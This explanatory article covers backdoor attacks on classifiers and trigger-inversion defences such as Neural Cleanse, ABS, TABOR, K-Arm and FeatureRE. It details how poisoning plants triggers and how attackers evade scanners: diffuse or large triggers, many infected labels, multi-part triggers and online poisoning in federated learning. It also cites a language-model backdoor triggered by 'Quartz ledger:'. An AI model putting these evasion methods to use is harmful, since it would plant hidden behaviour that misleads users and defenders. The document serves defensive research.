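# Recovering backdoor triggers from model weights, and the limits of this defence against attackers who adapt online

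## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender see?

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or transformation chosen by the attacker. The model works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the classic example, a street-sign classifier that read stop signs correctly but reported a speed limit when a stop sign had a yellow Post-it note on it. Backdoored models can reach users because many pay an outside firm to train their models, and many others download a trained model and adapt it. In both cases, users have to trust whoever trained the model.

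Trigger inversion, also called trigger reverse engineering, is a family of defences that try to work out the trigger from the finished model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the first such method to *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). The defender searches the model for an input change that activates a backdoor, then uses the result to filter inputs or repair the model. The planted trigger is the pattern the attacker used in training, and the recovered trigger is the pattern the search finds. Some of the method's problems arise because these two patterns can differ. Others arise because a defender usually runs the search once, on a fixed copy of the model, while the attacker may still be free to change the attack.

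### Classifiers, weights and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. It is written $F_\Theta: \mathbb{R}^N \to \mathbb{R}^M$, where $N$ is the number of values in the input and $M$ is the number of labels. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $N$ is 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 brightness values. The function outputs a probability for each label, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest probability. $\Theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the function. An image classifier can have millions of them. A neural network arranges its weights in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function.

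Training sets the weights. The trainer feeds in labelled examples and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The trainer lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, and repeats this many times.

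Trigger inversion uses the same calculus but holds the weights fixed and changes the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel value. To find what would push a picture of a stop sign towards the label "speed limit", a defender computes the loss for that label. If the gradient entry for one pixel value is −0.4, then raising that value by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.004 and makes "speed limit" slightly more probable. The defender adjusts all the pixels in this way over many steps, searching for a change that the model responds to. The defender needs the weights to do this, because computing the gradient means working backwards through every layer. The method also requires inputs that can change by small amounts, as pixel values can. Words can't be changed this way, so language models call for different methods.

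### Planting a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data by slipping altered examples into it. Wang and colleagues reproduce the method from *BadNets*. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, which is the class the backdoor will assign to inputs that contain the trigger. In their tests, the trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner that covers roughly 1% of the image (24 by 24 pixels on a photograph of 224 by 224). The attacker stamps the square on a random subset of the training images, changes their labels to the target label, and trains on the mixture as usual. The stamped images made up 10% to 20% of the training data in these experiments, but an attacker can succeed with far less. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) cites successful attacks on web-scale datasets that altered only about 100 examples.

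The attacker does not have to change the training procedure. Every stamped image carries the target label, so the network lowers its loss by learning to detect the square. Gu and colleagues picture two networks side by side, one that reads the sign and another that looks only for the trigger and overrules the first when it finds one. The user has normally fixed the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network. Poisoning the training data instead makes one set of weights do both jobs. A defender who opens the file sees the expected layers in the expected sizes, filled with numbers that nobody can interpret by eye.

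Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. For example, a test set might have 1,000 photographs of traffic signs, 100 of which show speed limits, the target label. If the model classifies 965 of the 1,000 correctly, its clean accuracy is 96.5%. To measure attack success rate, the tester stamps the square on the 900 photographs that show something else. If the model classifies 876 of them as speed limits, the attack success rate is 876/900, or 97.3%.

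Those counts are invented, but they are close to the results for the traffic-sign model that Wang and colleagues trained. It had an attack success rate of 97.40% and a clean accuracy of 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for the same network trained without poisoned data. A user who tested the poisoned model on held-out photographs could easily attribute the 0.32-point drop to chance. The largest drop across their four tasks was 2.62 points, for a face recogniser.

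A defence has to be judged on both clean accuracy and attack success rate, since a model that answers "give way" to every photograph has an attack success rate of zero here but is useless. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 published backdoor defences and found that clean accuracy was reported for only about 48% of those from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences.

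The same terms apply to language models with small changes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned examples then teach it to go along with the wrong suggestion whenever the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:". Here, attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model adopts the wrong suggestion, and it is near 100% for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy stays at about 88%.

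### What the defender holds

Wang and colleagues assume the defender has the trained model with its weights, a small set of correctly labelled samples called the clean set, and enough computing power to test and modify the model. The defender does not have the training data, where the stamped images would be visible, and does not know the trigger or whether a backdoor exists. Abad and colleagues describe the clean set as a standard assumption in the literature. They are more critical of the many methods that require clean samples from the original training data, which someone who downloads a model from a public repository is unlikely to have.

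Khilar gives the defender the suspect model's base model and a few harmless fine-tunes of that base, so the defender can subtract one set of weights from another without running the suspect. By contrast, a customer who can reach a model only through an online service has no weights and cannot compute gradients directly, so they cannot use trigger inversion in its usual form.

Once the model is in use, the defender can also see live inputs. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) builds a defence on this. Before deployment, the attacker has a large advantage because the defender has to guess the trigger from a vast space of possible patterns. But the attacker has to present the trigger to activate the backdoor, and the defender then receives it, mixed in with ordinary traffic. Offline inference, which means inferring the trigger from a fixed copy of the model outside live operation,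 can't use this evidence. Abad and colleagues class *Neural Cleanse* as an offline defence.

### Triggers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it, and even honestly trained models are vulnerable. Wang and colleagues distinguish adversarial examples from backdoors because the alteration works on one image and fails on others, whereas a trigger sends arbitrary images from different classes to the same target label. This suggests searching for a trigger by optimising a single change over many clean images at once and checking whether the model then assigns them all the same label.

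The boundary between a backdoor and an ordinary weakness in a model is not firm. NIST describes universal perturbations, which are single small changes that cause errors on most images, even when nobody has tampered with the model. Khaddaj and colleagues show that natural objects can have a similar effect. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, answer "tennis ball". They also made a backdoor out of hats by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged, so that every altered example still looked plausible. They argue that nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature without some assumption about the data or the attack, and that every defence therefore makes such an assumption, explicitly or implicitly.

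A recovered pattern that changes the model's prediction on many images shows that the model has a shortcut, but not that anyone put it there. This matters a good deal to a defender who wants to accuse a supplier, but less to one who only wants to remove the shortcut, since an attacker could also exploit one that arose naturally.

### One round of federated learning

Everything above treats the model as a finished file. Federated learning, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced for mobile phones, is training in which many clients send model updates to a server, which combines them round by round. A round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each of these clients trains the model further on its own data and returns the result. The server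 then takes a weighted average,

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1},$$

where $w^k_{t+1}$ is the model from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total. The next round starts from this average. The raw data never leaves the clients, which is good for privacy, but it also means that the server cannot check what anyone trained on. A malicious client can train on stamped and relabelled images and send back the outcome, although averaging with honest updates cancels most of a crude attempt, as *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports.

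### Three kinds of adaptive attacker

Papers on backdoors call an attacker "adaptive" in at least three situations, and a defence that works in one may be useless in another.

The most common meaning of "adaptive attack" comes from work on adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack that an adversary builds after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. For backdoors, the adaptive attacker trains against the defence before handing the model over. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) contains a typical test. Its defence relies on the fact that networks tend to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so the attack is designed to slow that learning down. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence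 and 0% with it. However, the defence's own designers wrote that attack, and a hostile party might try harder. Abad and colleagues count about 58% of defences as considering an adaptive attacker, but also write that tests against attackers who know the defence almost never happen, so "considering" presumably covers a wide range of effort.

A different attacker switches triggers while the weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues allow for several triggers that all lead to the same target label, and an attacker who planted a few can keep some unused at first. When the defender starts to block the white square, the attacker switches to another pattern. The attacker only has to submit inputs and needs no further access to training. But the patterns that work are already in the weights, so a sufficiently thorough search of a fixed copy could in principle find them all.

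That limit does not apply to an attacker who can keep poisoning later updates, as in federated learning. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes malicious clients who submit backdoored updates over several rounds, partly because a backdoor from a single client may fade as training goes on. In *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker also chooses each update in response to the current state of the shared model. The attacker learns this strategy beforehand in a simulator, then applies it during the real training.

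An online adaptive attacker changes the attack while the system runs, as the trigger-switcher and the continuing poisoner both do. The attacker who trained against the defence is not online, however much they knew about it, because they stopped acting before the defender started. Real attackers can combine these abilities. For example, the attacker that Li and colleagues simulate knows the server's defence in advance and also acts in every round for which the server selects a malicious client.

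### Infer, then counter

*Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term infer-then-counter for defences that first infer the attack and then adapt to it. Its example is trigger inversion followed by repair, which can be described as a four-step loop.

1. Infer. The defender searches the model for a change that sends clean inputs to a given label, and repeats the search for the other labels.
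2. Decide. The defender judges whether any recovered trigger is suspicious enough to act on. A lax standard flags tennis balls, and a strict one lets real backdoors through.
3. Counter. The defender rejects inputs that set off the same response as the recovered trigger, or applies unlearning, which means fine-tuning the model on inputs that carry the recovered trigger but keep their correct labels.
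4. Check. The defender measures clean accuracy and attack success rate again. Only the recovered trigger is available for this, so a success rate near zero leaves open whether the planted one still works.

Li and colleagues object that this approach requires knowing in advance what kind of attack to look for, and that it can't counter an attacker who adapts online because its inference and adaptation happen offline. An attacker who switches triggers can wait until the check is over and then present a different pattern. A client that poisons its updates changes the weights themselves, so the model the server sends out in the next round is not the one that passed the check. In the 2024 paper's standard backdoor simulation, 5 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10% of clients per round. If the sampling is random, about 42% of rounds include at least one malicious client, which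 is roughly 400 rounds in a run of 1,000. The defender could run the loop again after each of these rounds, but would have to finish all four steps before the next poisoned update arrived.

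## How does Neural Cleanse recover a trigger?

In Neural Cleanse, the defender looks for the smallest input change that makes the model predict each label, and suspects a backdoor if one label needs a much smaller change than the rest.

### The shortcut

Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as dividing a space into regions, one for each label. In their simplest drawing, the space is a line with the images of class A at one end, class B in the middle and class C at the other end. Moving every image into A's region means moving the C images all the way across B's, which takes a large change. A backdoor with target label A adds a second dimension, which measures how much of the trigger an image contains. A short move along this dimension takes any image into A's region.

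Let $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ be the smallest change that sends every image to label $i$, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of the planted trigger for target label $t$. The method relies on two inequalities:

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The left-hand inequality follows from what a trigger is. If the planted trigger sends every image to $t$, the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the trigger. The right-hand inequality is an assumption. It holds if the attacker kept the trigger small, which Wang and colleagues expect because small triggers are harder to notice, and if no change of similar size sends every image to another label.

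### What the search minimises

The defender first needs a way to write down "a change to the image" that gradient descent can adjust. Wang and colleagues use a stamping formula:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the stamped one, $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel, and $c$ is its colour channel (red, green or blue). The pattern $\Delta$ is a full-sized image that contains the trigger's colours. The mask $m$ has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows through. A mask value of 0 leaves the original pixel unchanged, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. For example, if a pixel has brightness 100, the pattern has brightness 255 there, and the mask is 0.2, then the stamped pixel has brightness 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131. The white square from the earlier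 examples has a mask of 1 in the bottom right corner and 0 everywhere else.

Neural Cleanse lets each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1, although a real sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't. This lets the defender follow a gradient and improve the mask in small steps. If only zeros and ones were allowed, there would be no gradient to follow, and a 32 by 32 pixel image would have $2^{1024}$ possible masks, too many to try one by one.

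The search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

$X$ is the clean set, $y_t$ is the label being tested, and $f$ is the model. The classification loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which for a single image is the negative natural log of the probability $f$ gives $y_t$. This loss is 0.69 when the probability is 50% and 0.01 when it is 99%. The search uses one mask and one pattern for all the images in $X$.

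The second term measures the mask's size using $|m|$, its L1 norm. This is the sum of the mask's values, so an opaque 4-by-4-pixel square has a norm of 16. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much classification loss can rise in exchange for a smaller mask. Suppose one candidate has a norm of 12 and a loss of 0.05, and another has a norm of 60 and a loss of 0.02. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, the totals are 0.17 and 0.62, so the search favours the smaller mask. With $\lambda$ = 0.0001, they are 0.0512 and 0.026, so it favours the larger one.

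Penalising the sum of the mask values also affects the shape of the recovered trigger. Each extra unit of mask adds a penalty of $\lambda$, however faint or opaque the mask already is at that pixel. Mask values therefore shrink towards zero at pixels that lower the classification loss by less than $\lambda$ per unit of mask. The result tends to be a few strongly altered pixels, so the penalty suits a sticker better than a faint tint over the whole picture.

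### Adjusting λ during the search

No fixed $\lambda$ suits every label. If $\lambda$ is too low, the search can replace the whole image with something that resembles the target class, which would work on any model. The mask becomes too faint to change the images' labels if $\lambda$ is too high. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the recovered trigger sends at least 99% of the clean images to $y_t$. They report that detection is not sensitive to the exact percentage.

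The code released with the paper, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), starts $\lambda$ at zero so that the search first finds any change that works. Once at least 99% of the images have reached the label for ten steps in a row, the code sets $\lambda$ to a small positive value. After each further run of ten successful steps, it raises $\lambda$ to shrink the mask, by default by a factor of 1.5. After ten steps in a row below 99%, it lowers $\lambda$ by a factor of about 1.8. The code keeps a copy of the smallest mask that has met the 99% requirement, and stops early once that mask has almost stopped shrinking. To keep the mask between 0 and 1, it optimises an unrestricted number $u$ for each pixel and sets $m = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(u) + \tfrac{1}{2}$, where tanh is a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1.

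This procedure will usually also find a working trigger for an uninfected label, since it keeps relaxing the penalty until one appears. A 99% success rate on the clean images is therefore not evidence of a backdoor, and the defender has to judge by the trigger's size alone. Gradient descent may also find a mask that is small but not the smallest possible, so the measured norm is only an estimate of $\delta_{\forall\to i}$.

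### Comparing the labels

For a model with ten labels, the searches produce ten masks, each with its own norm. Wang and colleagues compare these norms with one another, because no fixed norm counts as suspicious. The amount of change needed to reach a label depends on the images and on how different the classes are. With this comparison, the defender doesn't need a clean model for reference.

The comparison uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The defender takes the median of the norms, then the distance of each norm from that median, then the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label is

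$$\text{index}_i = \frac{\big|\,|m_i| - \text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

In normally distributed data, half of the points lie within about 0.6745 standard deviations of the median. Multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, therefore makes it comparable to a standard deviation, as *outliers_mad function*, the documentation for a statistical routine, explains. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well here because one very small norm would inflate it, making that norm harder to detect as an outlier.

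Take an invented model with ten labels and these mask norms:

12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66, 70, 74

The median is 60.5, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. The distances from it, in the same order, are 48.5, 8.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 5.5, 9.5 and 13.5, and their median is 5.5. The first label's index is 48.5 / (1.4826 × 5.5), or about 5.9. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose index is above 2 and whose norm is below the median, so it flags this one. The last label, with a norm of 74, has an index of about 1.7. Neural Cleanse would not flag it even if its index were above 2, because an unusually large mask means only that the label is hard to reach.

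Now suppose the attacker planted backdoors for five of the ten labels:

12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 61, 63, 66, 70, 74

The median falls into the gap between the two groups, at 38.5. Every label is now far from it, the MAD rises to 25, and the index of the first label drops to 26.5 / (1.4826 × 25), or about 0.7. The norm of 12 has not changed, and anyone who looked at the list would see two groups. The test flags nothing, because the infected labels have become half of the population against which it compares them. (An infected label is one that some backdoor targets.)

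The test also needs a fair number of labels. Used as described, it can never flag a binary classifier. With only two labels, both norms are equally far from the median, so the MAD equals that distance and both anomaly indices are 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the norms are.

### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six infected models and their clean counterparts. They poisoned four of the models themselves with white squares, following *BadNets*. These four were trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), YouTube Face (faces) and PubFig (also faces). The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, are face recognisers with 2,622 labels. They came from the developers of a different attack, which designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons strongly and does not need the original training data.

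All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and all six clean ones stayed below 2. In each infected model, the target label had a smaller mask than any uninfected label. These searches used the training images, which the defender described in the paper would not have. But Wang and colleagues repeated the detection with half of the test images, and the infected models again scored above 3 and the clean ones below 2.

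| Model | Labels | Planted mask norm | Recovered mask norm | Neuron overlap | Labels wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 0.81 | 0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 0.89 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 0.58 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0.12 | 0 |

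The method found the right target label every time, but it did not always find the planted trigger. In the four models with white squares, the recovered trigger appeared in the right corner and looked roughly like the original, but some pixels were missing and, in the colour models, many were not white. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty removes any pixel the backdoor does not need. On PubFig, a mask with 30% of the planted trigger's norm was enough to activate the backdoor.

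In the two Trojan models, the recovered trigger was in a different part of the image from the planted one and looked nothing like it. It was about 11 times smaller in Trojan Square and 6 times smaller in Trojan Watermark. The recovered triggers still worked in every model, with success rates above 97.5%. Wang and colleagues think that tuning particular neurons also disturbs others, so a wide range of patterns can activate the same backdoor, and the search returns the most compact of them.

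The overlap column compares the neurons most important to the planted trigger with those most important to the recovered one. Wang and colleagues took the top 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer for each trigger, then divided the number in both groups by the number in either group. A value of 1 means the groups are identical. The white-square models score between 0.58 and 0.89, while the Trojan models score about 0.1. Low overlap hardly matters for detection, because any small trigger reveals the target label. It matters more for repair, because a defender who removes the neurons behind the recovered trigger may leave most of those behind the planted one in place.

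With so many labels in YouTube Face, the 23 wrong flags are not very surprising. Wang and colleagues take an index above 2 to mean a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier. But in a normal distribution, about 2.3% of points lie more than two standard deviations below the middle, so about 29 of the 1,283 labels would be flagged even without a backdoor. The clean YouTube Face model produced no flags, so the norms evidently don't follow a normal distribution closely, and the 95% is best treated as a rough guide. Wang and colleagues don't consider the extra flags a serious problem, because the flagged labels really are easier to reach than the others, and repairing them along with the infected one reduced clean accuracy by less than 1%.

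False alarms matter more to a defender who plans to accuse a supplier. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a US intelligence research programme that had outside teams scan thousands of clean and backdoored models. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but report that natural triggers, like the tennis ball, caused a substantial number of false alarms.

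One of the teams built a second check for this, called Ex-Ray. It takes a recovered trigger that turns images of class V into class T and compares two sets of internal features: those that change when the trigger is stamped on V, and those that distinguish V from T without it. If the sets largely overlap, the trigger is just a small pattern that captures the real difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray rejects it. Reese and colleagues report that this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

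The result can also depend on which copy of the model the defender scans. Companies often compress a model before use by storing its weights with fewer bits. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) planted the standard *BadNets* backdoor in models for GTSRB and CIFAR-10, then scanned compressed copies. With 8-bit weights, Neural Cleanse and the four other defences they tried all missed the backdoor, which still worked more than 99% of the time. With 4-bit weights, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor on GTSRB but not on CIFAR-10. This is a small test with one kind of attack, and a defender who receives the full-precision model can scan it before compressing it. That would not be enough against backdoors that stay dormant until the model is compressed, which Pandey and Ye also mention.

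### Running cost

The search runs once per label, so the running time grows with the number of labels. On YouTube Face, it took an average of 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics card (an Nvidia Titan X), or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 labels. For the larger Trojan models, a full scan could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the search finds an approximate trigger within the first few iterations and then refines it. They therefore rank the labels by mask norm after every iteration and stop when more than 50 of the 100 smallest have stayed the same from one iteration to the next for ten iterations. They then run the full search only on the top 100 labels and on another 100 chosen at random to estimate the normal spread. On YouTube Face, the first stage took 35 minutes and the second 44, about 1.3 hours in total. The target label's index was 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the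 full scan, and the faster method wrongly flagged only 9 other labels.

Stopping early can miss an infected label whose mask shrinks slowly at first. Reese and colleagues show a model from the TrojAI competitions in which the target label's mask was still larger than those of many other labels until the fifth round of optimisation. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that avoids a single cut-off. It works on one label at a time and repeatedly chooses which to continue with, partly at random, so that it can return to labels it has set aside. It favours labels whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, and the second criterion eventually exposes an infected label that started slowly. According to Reese and colleagues, this cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every label, and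 slightly improves accuracy.

Other tasks multiply the number of searches. An object detector, which finds and names several things in one picture, can have a backdoor that affects any of the boxes it draws. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took about 50 hours on average per detector, in a competition that allowed 10 minutes.

### Where detection fails

Wang and colleagues tried to defeat their own method with more complicated triggers, but these did not help the attacker much. They replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels in all four of their own models, and tried triangles and checkerboards on GTSRB, and still detected every backdoor.

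Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor if the trigger is large. In a test on GTSRB, the white square used as the trigger was enlarged from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. The recovered mask grew with it, and once the square was larger than 14 by 14, or about 19% of the image, the target label's mask norm no longer stood out from those of the other labels. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image on MNIST and 39% on YouTube Face. Neural Cleanse attributes the difference to the number of labels. Its explanation is that with more labels, it takes a larger change to make the model assign every image to an uninfected label, so a larger trigger can still stand out as unusually small.

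They add that people notice large triggers more easily. That is true of a white square covering a fifth of a road sign, but it offers no protection where nobody looks at the images. An attacker can also spread a change over the whole picture so thinly that nobody would see it, as *Checkerboard* (2026) does. Neural Cleanse gave its poisoned models anomaly indices of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a 100-class selection from ImageNet, both well below the threshold. *Checkerboard* attributes this to the L1 penalty, which favours small local patches.

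Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *CLIP-Inspector* when they adapted Neural Cleanse to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Most of their attacks also altered the whole image. Backdoored models received higher anomaly scores than clean ones 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

An attacker can also infect many labels, each with its own trigger, as in the second invented example. On GTSRB, the outlier test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels (18.6%) were infected. The limits were 3 of 10 labels on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. With the invented norms, the test would still have worked with four of ten labels infected, presumably because those norms are more tightly bunched than real ones.

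Attackers can evade detection this way with little loss of performance. Models trained on MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig could hold a separate trigger for every label without losing clean accuracy. The average attack success rate fell only on YouTube Face, once more than 15.6% of the labels were infected. The search for triggers still works in this case, but the test that flags infected labels fails. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues recovered a trigger for every infected label, all of them smaller than those of the uninfected labels and similar in appearance to the planted ones. They suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the triggers by eye, or repair every label without waiting for the test to flag it.

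Several triggers for one label raise a different difficulty, since a single run is likely to recover only one of them.

The standard search also misses triggers that work only on some source classes. For example, a sticker might make the model classify stop signs as speed limits but have no effect on any other sign. The search looks for one change that moves 99% of all clean images to the target label, so it never finds the small mask for such a sticker. To find these triggers, Wang and colleagues search each pair of source and target labels separately, using only images from the source class, and then compare the norms of all the pairs. They used this method to detect a backdoor they had planted for one pair of digits in an MNIST model.

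MNIST has only 90 such pairs. YouTube Face has more than 1.6 million, and at 14.6 seconds each the scan would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues proposed dividing the labels into groups and narrowing them down, so that the computation grows by a factor of log *N* instead of *N*, where *N* is the number of labels, but left the detailed evaluation for later. Two years later, Shen and colleagues still gave this quadratic growth as the reason many existing scanners could hardly handle models with many classes.

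## What if the trigger is not a small patch?

In 2021, Veldanda and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on eight backdoored models, and it identified the right target label for only two of them. They were comparing it with their own defence, NNoculation, so they had a reason to pick attacks that break Neural Cleanse's assumptions. Still, they used the original code where they could, and the attacks are fairly ordinary. Half of the models are face recognisers whose triggers are things people wear, such as sunglasses or lipstick.

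Both successes were on traffic-sign models. The trigger in one was a Post-it note whose position varied, and the trigger in the other was the Gotham filter, a photo effect that alters the whole picture. The second success is a little surprising, because a stamped mask describes a filter poorly. But the search only has to find some small pattern that activates the backdoor, and that model evidently had one.

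The sunglasses trigger was large, and Neural Cleanse recovered triggers of the wrong size, shape and colour. When the testers supplied the target label, it could sometimes find small pieces of the real trigger. Unlearning with what it found cut the attack success rate on the sunglasses model from 99.98% to 38.09%.

In the all-to-all attack, the trigger has no single target label but makes a digit classifier add one to its answer, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 4 becomes a 5. Neural Cleanse misses it for the same reason that it misses triggers limited to some source classes. For the label 4, for example, the search requires a trigger that converts 99% of the images of the other nine digits, but even the planted trigger converts only the 3s, about a ninth of them.

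The two-part trigger consists of a red square and a yellow triangle, and neither shape activates the backdoor on its own. The repair reduced the attack success rate only from 99.9% to 99.82%, even though the testers had supplied the target label. Gradient descent probably works poorly here, because a mask that contains only one of the shapes gets little or no reward.

Most methods that followed Neural Cleanse keep its basic plan. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form as a classification loss plus a penalty on the trigger, such as mask size. A successor can use a different penalty, work through the labels in a different order, or define the stamped image $x'$ differently. It can also use the network's internals instead of the pixels.

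### ABS: stimulating single neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation, or ABS, came out in the same year as Neural Cleanse and starts from the neurons. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it passes on. ABS assumes that a backdoor depends on a single neuron, which pushes the model towards the target label whenever it is active enough. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, describe the procedure:

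1. Run a clean image through the model. Hold the other neurons in a layer at their normal activations, vary one neuron, and record how the output for each label responds.
2. Repeat this for the other neurons, and keep the ten that most sharply raise the output for one label.
3. For each of the ten, search for an input pattern that strongly activates it.
4. Stamp the pattern on other clean images. If it sends more than 88% of them to the label, report a backdoor.

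This does not depend on the size of the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) lists that as an advantage of the method, and adds that ABS needs only one clean image per label and can detect some triggers that are not pixel patterns, such as filters.

ABS looks for a single neuron that can activate the backdoor, so an attacker can evade it by training a backdoor that needs several neurons at once. The two-part trigger does this without extra effort, because the network has to detect both the square and the triangle. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) proposed that attack for this reason, and ABS missed it in the 2021 test as well.

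Qiu and colleagues found that ABS can fail against an ordinary white square too. They poisoned 11% of the training data, roughly what the Neural Cleanse experiments used, and the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. ABS missed the backdoor and gave the model almost the same scores as clean models. They think very heavy poisoning, such as the 50% they also tried, concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it across the network. If that is right, the assumption that a few neurons carry the backdoor fails for most realistic attacks, since attackers prefer to poison as little as possible.

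### TABOR and K-Arm: a better search for the same thing

TABOR (2020) keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse and adds penalties. According to *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), these penalties target large recovered triggers that do not overlap the planted one, and triggers that cover the planted one but surround it with useless noise. K-Arm, described above, also keeps the trigger format and changes only how the search divides its time among the labels.

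Neither change helps much when the trigger is not a patch. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 models, with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each attack. For patches, TABOR caught all 20 backdoored models with three false alarms, and K-Arm caught all 20 with none. For a photo filter, TABOR caught 5 and K-Arm caught none. For WaNet, which warps the image slightly, TABOR caught 3 and K-Arm caught 9. For an input-aware attack, which generates a different pattern for each image, TABOR caught 3 and K-Arm caught 2.

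ABS caught more of the models with filter triggers (13) and warp triggers (11) than either of the other two methods, as one would expect of a method that does not depend on a fixed set of pixels. It caught only 3 of the input-aware models.

### FeatureRE, step by step

A single mask and pattern can describe a patch, which puts the same pixels in every image, but not a warp, whose effect on a pixel depends on the pixels nearby. Wang, Mei and colleagues propose a method, FeatureRE, that assumes the network's internal response to the trigger is still the same every time.

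One approach splits the model into two parts at its last convolutional layer, near its output. The first part, $A$, turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and the second part, $B$, turns those features into a label. A working backdoor has to override whatever else is in the picture, so setting a few features to certain values should make $B$ output the target label regardless of the other features.

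For example, suppose an image has the features (2, 5, 1, 7), and the backdoor responds when the third feature is 9. Then $B$ outputs the target label for (2, 5, 9, 7) and for (8, 0, 9, 3). All the feature lists with a 9 in third place form a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of possible features. Wang, Mei and colleagues plotted the features of models with six different attacks, and most of the triggered images lay close to such a slice, while the clean ones did not.

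FeatureRE searches for the slice and for an image change that leads there:

$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \ell\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\, y_t\big), \qquad t = \text{mean}\big(m\odot A(F(X))\big)$$

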